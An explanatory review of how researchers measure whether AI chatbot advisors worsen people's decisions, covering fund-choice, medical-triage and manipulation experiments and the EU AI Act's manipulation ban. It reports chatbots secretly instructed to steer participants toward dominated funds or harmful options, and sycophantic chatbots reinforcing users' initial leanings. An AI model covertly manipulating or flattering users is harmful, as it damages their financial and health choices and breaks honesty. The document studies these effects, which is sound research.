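# Measuring whether AI advisors make people's decisions worse

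## What these experiments ask and how they are built

Experiments on AI advisors compare people who make a decision with help from an AI system, usually a chatbot, with people who make the same decision without it. Researchers define which choices are bad for the person choosing, then count how often each group makes one. They adapted this method from randomised trials in medicine and economics, and from psychology experiments on advice, which began before today's chatbots existed.

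In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked online participants to choose between two index funds that followed the same market index and differed only in their fees. The participants' pay depended on their choice. One fund took 2 units of money out of every payment and 9% of the final balance; the other took 6 units out of every payment and 3% at the end. Whatever the market does, the first fund leaves more money for someone paying in 45 units at a time, and the second leaves more for someone paying in 80. Of the 300 participants who had no advice, 36.3% picked the fund that was worse for them, which economists call the dominated option. Another group first exchanged messages with a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two funds, selected at random. When the chatbot promoted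 the worse fund, 65.6% of participants chose it, compared with 12.8% when it promoted the better one.

If an investor talks to the chatbot and then chooses badly, her choice alone does not show that the chatbot caused it, because more than a third of people choose badly with no advice at all. We would need to know what she would have chosen at the same moment without the chatbot, and nobody can observe that. Outside the laboratory, people who ask a chatbot for help may also be less sure of themselves, or face harder decisions, than people who don't ask, so they might choose badly more often even without it.

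Random assignment solves this problem for groups, though not for individuals. If chance decides who gets the advisor, both groups end up with roughly equal proportions of confident people and of people who are good at arithmetic. Researchers can then use the group without the advisor to estimate what the other group would have done without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of controlled experiments on AI tools, explains in its glossary that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to differences that already existed.

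The quantity of interest is a subtraction. Call the share of choices in a group that fall on an option the study has classed as bad for the chooser the harmful-decision rate. Then:

average effect of assistance = harmful-decision rate with the advisor − harmful-decision rate without it

A positive number means people chose worse with the advisor. The effect is 65.6 − 36.3 = 29.3 percentage points for the chatbot that promoted the worse fund and about −24 points for the chatbot that promoted the better fund.

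This is an average effect, so we can't tell from it whose choices changed. The 29.3 points are the percentage of people the chatbot moved from a good choice to a bad one, minus the percentage it moved from a bad choice to a good one. If it moved nobody from bad to good, then it caused 29.3 of every 65.6 bad choices in that group, about 45%, and the rest would have happened anyway.

Assignment in the fund study was only partly random. Some groups needed live matching with another participant, so the researchers ran the groups one after another on different weekdays, and the groups differed somewhat in background. Adjusting for the measured differences changed the estimates little (to 30.2 and −21.6 points). The researchers did randomize which fund the chatbot promoted, so the gap of roughly 53 points between the two halves of the chatbot group is more reliable than either half's comparison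 with the no-advice group.

The comparison is also less reliable if people in the unassisted group consult an AI system on their own, which online participants can easily do in another browser tab. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns of this problem. Secret help from an ordinary chatbot would make a helpful advisor look less useful than it is and a harmful one look more harmful.

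### The parts of a study

A study starts with a task whose options the researchers can rank. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues wrote short hypothetical scenarios for 233 participants, some about purchases and some about emotional trouble such as a conflict with another person. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were to withdraw, to vent or to blame oneself.

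Most designs then record a first choice before any advice is given. Sabour and colleagues had participants rate the options. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had participants mark a belief on a scale from 0 to 100 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Researchers can then see who changed their answer and in which direction. In the fund study, investors fixed the size of their payments before they saw the exact fees, but they had not chosen a fund when the chatbot conversation began. The study therefore gives the share of bad choices in each group but cannot show how many people changed their minds. Asking for a first answer may make the measured effect of the advice too small, since a person who has committed to an answer might defend it.

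Researchers then assign each participant to a group. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, each participant talked to one of three chatbots. The neutral advisor was told to help the user and had no option to promote. The directed advisor was secretly given an option to promote, and the third chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal plus a set of established psychological tactics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) assigned 1,500 participants to no chat, a baseline chatbot, or a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users and agree with what they already think. Each participant worked through ten of thirty tasks.

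The conversation is usually short. Investors in the fund study had to send between one and ten messages. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges. Their comparison group turned over information cards that were slanted towards one side of the question.

Participants then make their final choice, which is the main outcome. If the choice is incentivised, like the one between the funds, it affects what they are paid or receive. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for their final stance, then used two tests of whether they would act on it, a commitment in principle and a commitment of money.

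The experiments end with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they did. Debriefing matters more here than in most survey research, because a directed advisor may have left people with bad ideas about money or health. Sabour and colleagues told every participant the purpose of the study and the best option in each scenario. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so researchers measure small losses and treat them as indicators of larger ones.

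### Judges and advisors

Psychologists were already running the sequence of estimate, advice and revision in the 1990s, under the name of the judge–advisor system. The "judge" is simply the person who decides. In the first experiment of Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, 30 students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw the same questions again, each with their own earlier answer and an estimate drawn at random from those of previous participants, and gave a final answer. Accurate final answers earned a bonus. The standard measure in this tradition is

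weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. One of the questions was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first answers 1905, sees the advice 1830, and settles on 1885. The weight is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also about 0.27, so on average the students gave their own answers nearly three times as much weight as the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found an average of 0.39.

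Such averages can misrepresent what any one person does. In 58% of Yaniv's trials the weight was 0.3 or lower, and in 22% it was 0.7 or higher. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) therefore models advice-taking in two stages. People first decline the advice, adopt it or decide to compromise. Only those who compromise then pick a point between their own estimate and the advice.

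The weight of advice measures influence but cannot measure harm, because its formula doesn't include the correct answer. The canal opened in 1869, so moving from 1905 to 1885 cuts the student's error from 36 years to 16. Following the same advice completely, by moving to 1830, raises the error to 39 years.

Yaniv's data show the same separation. In the first experiment, advice reduced the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. In the third, a computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the student's first estimate or subtracting it, so half of the advice pointed away from the truth. Students gave the misleading half somewhat less weight than the helpful half, but they still gave it a weight of between 0.18 and 0.34, depending on their knowledge and on how far off the advice was. The average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4. People evidently have only a weak sense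 of when advice is wrong. Similarly, Bailey and colleagues found that the apparent quality of the advisor predicted how much weight people gave the advice, while its actual accuracy had no independent effect.

The measure also has limitations. It requires answers on a numerical scale, so it can't be used for a choice between two funds. It is also undefined when the advisor agrees with the person's first answer, because the denominator is then zero. This is a problem for research on chatbots, which often agree with users and can harm them by reinforcing a bad choice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it.

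*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the judge–advisor design to AI advice about pensions. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the simulated result. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one cautious, assigned at random, and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios, and 81% of participants changed something. Yet the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, did not differ detectably between the groups. The advice clearly changed how much risk people took, but the study cannot show whether it left anyone worse off, because everyone received advice and no single level of risk is correct for all savers.

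### Advice, persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Advice* is information or a recommendation given to someone who has a decision to make. Bailey and colleagues note that in the judge–advisor literature, advice can come from an algorithm, and the advisor need not argue for anything. In the fund case, a message with a calculation of what each fund would charge on payments of 45 units is advice.

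*Persuasion* is influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, whether or not it relies on good reasons. A chatbot instructed to promote the second fund is persuading when it urges that fund on someone paying in 80 units, even if all its figures are correct and the fund is the better one. Akbulut and colleagues call influence through facts and sound reasons rational persuasion.

*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, and it doesn't require false statements. For example, the chatbot could play on the investor's fear of looking foolish until she gives up on comparing the fees and takes the fund it is promoting.

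*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A chatbot told to conceal the first fund's management fee would deceive the investor if it wrote that the fund has no management fee, when the fee is 9%.

Sabour and colleagues draw the lines differently. They treat persuasion and manipulation as opposites, and they identify manipulation by covert influence that serves a hidden goal. On that reading, the chatbot in the fund study comes close to manipulation from the start, because investors did not know about its instructions. On the narrower reading, manipulation would require tactics in its messages that get around people's reasoning. The researchers gave the chatbot no such tactics, and their analysis of the transcripts scored how persuasive it was, which is a different property. The narrower reading is more useful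 for experiments because it separates the advisor's instructions from its methods, and testing for manipulation requires separate measurements.

Influence, harm and manipulation are therefore separate findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The chatbot that promoted the better fund had a large influence and reduced harm. Harm can also arise without manipulation. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows how a fully rational person can receive informative advice, see less reason to keep gathering costly information, and end up with a worse decision than she would have reached alone. Manipulative tactics can also fail. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

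Even influence needs to be measured directly, because people's impressions of an advisor are a poor guide to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or with no advice. They rated the chatbot as more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advisor, but donations did not differ across the three groups.

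## How a choice comes to be counted as harmful

A study's harmful-decision rate depends on which options its researchers class as bad. If they class one more option as bad, the rate can rise even though nobody has chosen differently. Researchers can class an option as bad because it is dominated, meaning that it leaves the chooser worse off however events turn out, because it is factually wrong, or because a panel of experts rejects it. They can also label the options themselves, or ask the choosers once they know the facts. Each standard requires assumptions about what is good for a person, and dominance requires the fewest.

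### Dominated options

In Greubel and colleagues' fund task, each investor received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods and chose a fixed amount to pay into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that earned no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%. There were two fund providers. Provider A charged an order fee of 2 units and a management fee of 9%, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

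The provider first takes its order fee out of the payment, and the remainder goes into the fund. The market then multiplies that remainder, and at the end the provider takes its percentage. The investor is left with

final balance = (x − order fee) × (1 − management fee) × M

where M stands for everything the market does to the six payments. M is about 4.2 if the index falls in every period and about 16.6 if it rises in every period. Both funds follow the same index, so M is the same for both, and only the first two factors can make one fund better than the other. Provider A leaves the investor with more money if

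(x − 2) × 0.91 > (x − 6) × 0.97

Multiplying out gives 0.91x − 1.82 > 0.97x − 5.82, which simplifies to 4 > 0.06x, or x < 66.7. Investors paid in whole units, so A was the better provider for payments up to 66 and B for payments of 67 or more. Roughly, A saves the investor 4 units on each payment but costs her an extra 6% of it, so B is better when 6% of the payment is more than 4 units.

The table shows whether this holds at four payments. The last column gives the cost of picking the wrong provider, converted at the study's rate of 400 units to the pound. The first figure is for an index that falls in every period, and the second is for one that rises in every period.

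| Payment (x) | A: (x − 2) × 0.91 | B: (x − 6) × 0.97 | Better provider | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 39.13 | 37.83 | A | 1.4p to 5.4p |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | A | 0.04p to 0.17p |
| 67 | 59.15 | 59.17 | B | 0.02p to 0.08p |
| 100 | 89.18 | 91.18 | B | 2.1p to 8.3p |

Greubel and colleagues also give a shortcut, which is to express the order fee as a percentage of the payment and add it to the management fee. For a payment of 45, the total is 13.4% for A and 16.3% for B. For a payment of 100, it is 11% for A and 9% for B. The shortcut always leads to the right provider in this task because multiplying the two fees gives the same result for both providers (2 × 9% = 6 × 3%).

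An investor's attitude to risk makes no difference to the ranking. After paying in 45 units, an investor who fears a falling market and one who hopes for a boom both have more money with A, whichever happens. Economists call this state-wise dominance, and it is a stronger condition than offering better odds. Suppose one bet pays £11 on heads and £21 on tails, and another pays £20 on heads and £10 on tails. The first bet offers better prizes at the same odds. But if the coin lands heads, the second pays £9 more, so a person who hates missing out could have a reason to take it. This can't happen with the two funds, because the worse fund never pays more, whatever the market does. The ranking therefore holds under the standard economic theory of choice under risk and, as the researchers note, under many of its rivals, including one built around regret.

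How much an investor should pay in (x) depends on her attitude to risk. A cautious person may reasonably pay in 20 units and a bold one 100. Investors therefore had to fix x before they saw the exact fees. Otherwise a chatbot could have talked someone into raising her payment from 45 to 100 and then choosing B. B would have been the right provider for 100, but the study could not have shown whether 100 was the right amount for her.

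The researchers still assume that investors want more money rather than less, and that investors care about no other difference between the providers. To protect the second assumption, the researchers gave the funds invented names and randomly assigned those names to the two fee structures, so that a liking for one name could not systematically favour A or B.

Dominance also shows only which option is worse, not by how much. An investor who pays in 67 units and picks A loses less than a tenth of a penny, but her choice counts as harmful just as much as one that loses 5p. The largest possible loss in the task is about 13p, for someone who pays in the minimum of 15 units, picks B and sees the index rise in every period. Participants earned £4.46 on average. With so little money at stake, a person could sensibly avoid the arithmetic by accepting a recommendation, and she might be no worse off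 overall if her time is worth a few pence. A study with a dominated option should therefore report the average loss alongside the harmful-decision rate.

In real savings the loss can be much larger, because fees compound over decades. But real products rarely differ only in fees. They may also differ in tax treatment, service or trading costs, and any of these differences could justify a higher fee. Dominated products also exist outside the laboratory. Greubel and colleagues cite one study in which Indian life-insurance agents on commission recommended strictly dominated policies, and another in which brokers sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. The fund task identifies harmful choices very reliably, but only for a narrow class of decisions. People also ask chatbots whether to change jobs or how to handle a family quarrel, and such questions rarely have a dominated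 answer.

### Wrong answers and expert verdicts

Questions of fact give the next most secure standard. A student who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1885 is wrong, whatever her preferences. To mark her wrong, the researcher only has to assume that the answer key is correct. But a wrong date doesn't in itself harm her, so to call it harmful the researcher also has to tie it to her interests, as Yaniv did by paying a bonus for accuracy.

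A person may believe something false about a medicine and still take the right dose, or know all the facts and choose badly. Results are also an unreliable way to judge a decision. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still made a bad decision. A researcher who judges decisions by how they turned out will count some lucky gambles as good choices and some sensible precautions as bad ones. The fund task avoids this problem because the better fund wins in every market, so the better decision always leads to the better result.

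When there is no answer key, researchers can ask experts to judge the choice. They then assume that the experts know what is good for the person and broadly agree. If the experts disagree, the result can depend on how the researchers count their votes.

In an invented example, five physicians judge what people decide to do about a health problem. Three of the five think it harmful to wait a week before seeing a doctor, and all five think it harmful to stop a prescribed medicine. Of 100 people who talked to a chatbot, 40 decide to wait and 10 to stop the medicine, compared with 25 and 10 of 100 people who had no advice. If researchers count a choice as harmful when a majority of physicians do, the rates of harmful choices are 50% with the chatbot and 35% without it, so the chatbot appears to have raised harm by 15 percentage points. If they require unanimity, both rates are 10% and the effect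 disappears. If they weight each choice by the share of physicians who consider it harmful, the rates are 34% and 25%, a difference of 9 points.

None of these rules is obviously the right one, so researchers should publish each physician's verdict and show the result under each rule. Better evidence could settle a disagreement about how often such symptoms turn out to be serious. But the physicians may instead disagree about how much a wasted trip to the doctor matters compared with a small risk. That is a value judgment, and medical training doesn't give their view more authority than the patient's.

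### Labels set by the researchers

Many studies have neither an answer key nor a panel, and the researchers who write the scenarios also decide which options count as harmful. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, were excessive for the buyer, or would make the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional scenarios, the researchers classed withdrawal, venting and self-blame as maladaptive ways of coping.

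Some of these labels are more secure than others. Someone who pays for a product that doesn't exist gets nothing for her money, so that label is almost as secure as one based on dominance. Whether a product is excessive depends on the buyer's budget and plans, which a short scenario can only partly describe. The emotional labels are weaker still. Venting to a friend after a quarrel might prolong someone's anger, but it might also calm her down or lead the friend to offer good advice. Withdrawing is sensible if the other person is violent, and someone who started the quarrel may be right to blame herself a little. The effect of each response depends on how often she repeats it, who is listening and what she does next, and a hypothetical scenario ends before any of that happens.

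Participants were randomly assigned to groups that all faced the same options, so if people who talked to a directed advisor chose venting more often, the advisor did make venting more popular. Labeling venting harmful adds the claim that this was bad for them. Readers who reject that claim can still accept the finding about influence.

Researchers can test how much a result depends on a disputed label, such as counting venting as harmful, by moving that option out of the harmful class and recalculating the difference between the groups. The dispute hardly matters if most of the difference remains, but if the difference disappears, the study has mainly shown that a chatbot can get people to vent. Researchers should also decide on the labels before they see any choices, because someone who knows which options the advised group preferred could, even without meaning to, find reasons to call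 those options harmful.

### Choices with no wrong answer

Some tasks don't contain a bad option. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to divide a sum of money between a steady fund and a riskier one with higher potential gains, or to choose between two invented food supplements. One sleep supplement, for example, worked fast but could leave people groggy in the morning, while the other worked slowly with less risk of side effects. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for one option or the other.

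Such a task shows steering if people who talk to a chatbot that favours the risky fund end up with more money in it than people who talk to one that favours the steady fund. Steering towards either fund would count, whether it helped or harmed the person. A move into the steady fund may help a worried pensioner but cost a 25-year-old saver money. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart without an assumption about what each person needed.

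Akbulut and colleagues define outcome harm as a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's own interests. As a proxy, they measure whether people changed in the direction the chatbot was promoting, but not whether that change went against their interests. They call this measure "persuasive efficacy", a term that doesn't specify whether the influence was manipulative. Their results are good evidence about influence on financial and health choices, but they don't show how many participants ended up with a worse choice.

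Researchers could fill this gap by recording what the person wants before the conversation. If a participant says beforehand that she cannot afford to lose more than a tenth of her savings, and afterward she puts 80% of them into a fund that could easily lose half its value, researchers can call the change harmful by her own standard. In the supplement example, they could ask how much morning grogginess a person would accept to fall asleep sooner.

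Akbulut and colleagues also argue that manipulation is a harm in itself, even if the attempt fails or the result happens to be good, because it undermines a person's ability to think a matter through. They call this process harm. On this view, researchers can find harm in the messages without judging the choice. That position is coherent, but a person can suffer process harm and still choose well, so a count of manipulative messages cannot replace a harmful-decision rate.

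### The chooser's own informed judgement

Under the remaining standard, the person who made the choice judges it herself after learning the relevant facts. If she would then choose differently, the original choice counts as bad for her. Researchers who use this standard do not have to decide whether caution is better than boldness, or sleep better than a clear head. They can apply it to almost any decision, including the choices between the two funds and the two supplements above.

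Evaluators have to establish the facts of a choice before they consider satisfaction, because satisfaction alone is misleading. Greubel and colleagues asked investors to rate a chatbot's advice on a five-point scale. The average was 4.08 when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, so people were still fairly pleased with bad advice. The researchers suggest that a firm could treat unusually low satisfaction as a reason to audit its advisor, but they warn that satisfaction cannot establish whether the advice was bad.

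An informed second choice is a better measure, and researchers can collect one by letting participants revise their decision after the debriefing. They then assume that the debriefing informs people without pushing them, which is hard to guarantee. Participants who have just heard from a scientist that a chatbot misled them may switch because they think the scientist expects it. Others may stick with their first choice to avoid looking foolish, which would hide some of the harm. Researchers can reduce both problems by basing the payment on the second choice.

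Harm is harder to judge if the advisor has changed what the person wants. Suppose a chatbot convinces a cautious saver that taking risks is exciting, and she still prefers the risky fund after learning all the facts about the two funds. By the standard of informed judgement, nothing has gone wrong. Someone who disagrees must object to how the chatbot changed her preference, and that objection relies again on the premise about process. Recording people's goals before the conversation helps here too, although a person can have good reasons to change her goals.

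### The legal standard in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems based on both their methods and their actual or likely harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break the ban down into conditions that must all be met. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

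The introductory text of the Council of the European Union's version of the Act describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. The harm can build up over time, and the company behind the system need not have intended it. Ordinary advertising that complies with the law does not by itself count as harmful manipulation.

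Of these elements, the one an experiment measures most directly is whether people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. It does this by comparing them with an unassisted control group. The comparison cannot identify whose choices changed, but this may matter less in law than it seems, because the ban covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as one person's. The European Commission also draws on consumer law to interpret distortion, and under that law a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

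Researchers could in principle measure whether advice impairs people's ability to decide, but a bad choice does not prove that it has. An investor might understand the fees and still choose the worse fund because she trusts the chatbot. To test her ability, researchers would have to ask for something besides the choice itself. For example, they could ask both groups to work out which provider is better for a new payment, with no chatbot available. If the advised group did worse, the conversation would have damaged their understanding. Greubel and colleagues asked investors how confident they were and how much the advice had influenced them, but neither question tests understanding.

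The European Commission says an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. A questionnaire could test most of this knowledge. Investors in the fund study lacked one part of it because they did not know about the chatbot's instructions. Whether such a gap makes the impairment "appreciable" is a legal judgement that no test score can settle. Similarly, researchers can count false statements or appeals to fear in the transcripts, but a court would have to decide whether these techniques amount to purposeful manipulation.

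Experiments cannot directly measure one element, significant harm, so researchers have to extrapolate from small losses. An investor who pays in 45 units and picks the wrong provider loses about 3.3% of her final balance. On savings of £60,000, the same proportion would be about £2,000. Researchers who use that figure as evidence have to assume that people would follow the chatbot as readily with £2,000 at stake as they did with a few pence. Akbulut and colleagues instead defend the use of small losses by arguing that minor harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society. That is a reason for regulators to care, but it does not make any single loss significant.

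The law also covers harm to other people, whereas these experiments consider only harm to the chooser, such as picking an index fund with high fees. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives examples of both kinds of harm, such as chatbots that promote self-harm and chatbots that encourage users to commit violence.

Laws on financial advice come closer to the standard in the fund task. Greubel and colleagues note that EU rules on investment services already require firms to act in the client's best interests and to consider whether an equivalent product would suit the client. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending a more expensive product is not in a customer's best interest, all else being equal. The researchers propose making this a routine check. If two products offer the same benefits, but one never pays more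 than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it documents something about the client that reverses the ranking.

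## What the assisted group is compared with

The harmful-decision rate of an assisted group means little without another rate to compare it with. In the fund study, the comparison group was investors who had no advice. Other researchers compare the assisted group with people who use their ordinary sources, read a page of facts or talk to a different advisor. Some score the AI system without a human user, or ask the same people for an answer before and after the advice. The same chatbot can look harmful in some of these comparisons but not others, because they measure different things.

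| Compared with | What a difference shows | What stays mixed together or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The total effect of having the advisor | The facts, the conversation and the extra time spent on the decision |
| The person's usual sources | What would change if people switched to the advisor | How good the advisor is and how good the usual sources are |
| Static information | What a conversation adds to the same facts | Tailoring, persuasion and any facts that only the advisor gave |
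| A neutral AI advisor | The effect of the advisor's instructions | Any harm or benefit that both advisors cause |
| A human advisor | Whether AI advice works differently from human advice | Knowledge, effort, length and beliefs about who is giving the advice |
| The AI alone | What is gained or lost when a person takes part | How the person describes the problem and how she uses the answer |
| The same person before the advice | How far her answer moved | The effect of the advice and the effect of answering twice |

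### Help that people already have

Comparing the assisted group with a group that gets no help measures the total effect of having an advisor. If investors choose better after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have explained the fees to them, or the conversation may have kept them thinking about the fees a few minutes longer. Researchers can separate these explanations by having the unassisted group spend the same few minutes on the decision, for example by writing down reasons for and against each fund.

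People making real decisions often look something up or ask somebody. To find out what would happen if they used a chatbot instead, researchers have to let the control group use its usual sources. The result depends on how good those sources are. A chatbot might do worse than the usual sources in a country with an excellent public health website and better in a country without one. Some people's usual source is already a chatbot, so researchers should record what the control group used.

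Giving a comparison group static information helps separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the conversation. In the fund task, researchers could give one group a card with the shortcut for comparing the fees. If people with the card chose as well as people with a helpful chatbot, the conversation would have added nothing beyond the facts. A fair test is hard to build, though, because a chatbot gives different people different facts, which a single card can't match. One solution is to show each person in the control group a transcript of somebody else's conversation. A card must also be balanced to serve as a neutral baseline, and the cards used by Akbulut and colleagues were one-sided.

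### The Oxford medical study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared people who used a chatbot with people who used their own sources and with the chatbots alone. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants each read a description of a medical problem, written as if the problem were their own, and chose which healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also said which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

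There were ten such scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each description might point to. The researchers combined the four lists and counted a participant's second answer as correct if it included at least one condition on the combined list.

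The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups, with each participant answering at most two scenarios.

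They also tested each model without a human user, giving it the full text of each scenario and the same two questions, 60 times per scenario. The table shows the models' average scores next to the results for people.

| | Models alone | People using the models | People using their own sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | clearly better than people using the models |
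| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no detectable difference from people using the models |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition about a third of the time, while the chatbots alone did so almost every time. But only a comparison with the control group can show whether the chatbots made anyone's decisions worse.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot groups at choosing a course of action, which is the actual decision. The test statistics that Bean and colleagues report imply that each chatbot group scored within about 2 percentage points of the control group. With 600 answers per group, each difference has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so a chatbot could have made decisions slightly better or slightly worse. People in all four groups also tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. Without a control group,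 researchers might have blamed the chatbots for this.

People with a chatbot were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group. The control group's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so. This result measures understanding rather than choice, since someone may not realise that she has gallstones and still go to the right place for treatment.

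On their project page, Bean and colleagues say that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The study found this advantage for naming conditions but not for choosing a course of action. It also had no group that relied only on its own judgement. The control group could search, guess or do both, so the comparison cannot show how well people would have done without any help.

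During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average, 68.6%, was about 26 points below the models' 94.9%, and the participants' written answers were at least another 34 points lower. One reason for the first drop is that people left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the missing details came later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

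The second loss occurred because people could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, so their choices were barely more accurate than the full set of suggestions. The scoring rule may also have widened this gap, since a list needed only one correct condition to count as correct and a longer list has more chances to include one. The rule doesn't affect the results for course of action, where everyone picked a single option.

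The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. There is no known repeat of the trial with newer ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, which appeared in August 2026, still uses the Oxford trial as evidence of how patients fare with chatbots. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, but tested it on written cases without human users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that, for more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department. This result is worrying, but it doesn't show what patients would do with the advice.

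A newer model might reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial by asking better questions. It is harder to predict whether people would also get better at using the answers, and the trial's percentages are not estimates for current chatbots.

The result also depends on who uses the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% in the control group. There were only 68 students, but the difference is very large. Medical students probably know better than most people which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously. Some of the diseases were also rare. Nobody in the control group diagnosed granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, while 85.3% of the students with a model did. The Oxford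 scenarios described common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rare ones.

### The AI system on its own

The score of an AI system working alone is a useful benchmark when the person could have handed over the decision. A company that checks reviews for fakes can do this by sending every review to the software instead of its staff. A patient at home can't, because the Oxford models worked from a complete description that doctors had written, and she would have to write one herself. Her result depends on how well she describes her symptoms and how well she uses the answer. If she scores lower than the AI alone, that is a reason to improve how the two work together, but it isn't evidence that the AI harmed her.

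*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how much the benchmark matters. People either judged whether hotel reviews were fake or identified birds in pictures, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, but on the reviews the AI alone was 4 points more accurate than people with the AI.

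Vaccaro and colleagues use two terms for these comparisons. *Human augmentation* means that people with AI do better than people alone. *Human–AI synergy* means that they do better than both people alone and AI alone, so it is much harder to achieve.

To combine experiments that measure performance in different units, they use a statistic called Hedges' g:

g = c × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

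The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, pooled across the two groups. Small samples tend to exaggerate the result, and the factor c corrects for this. For two separate groups with N people in total, c is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9).

Suppose 50 people with a chatbot average 65 on a test, 50 people without one average 60, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is half a standard deviation. The small-sample correction, c, is 0.99, so Hedges' g is 0.50. With five people in each group, c would be 0.90 and g would be 0.45.

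Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, applied this measure to 420 papers on generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons (effect sizes), people with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53, which would be a gain of about 5 points on the test in the example. Across the 171 comparisons in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an average g of −0.35, or a loss of 3.5 points.

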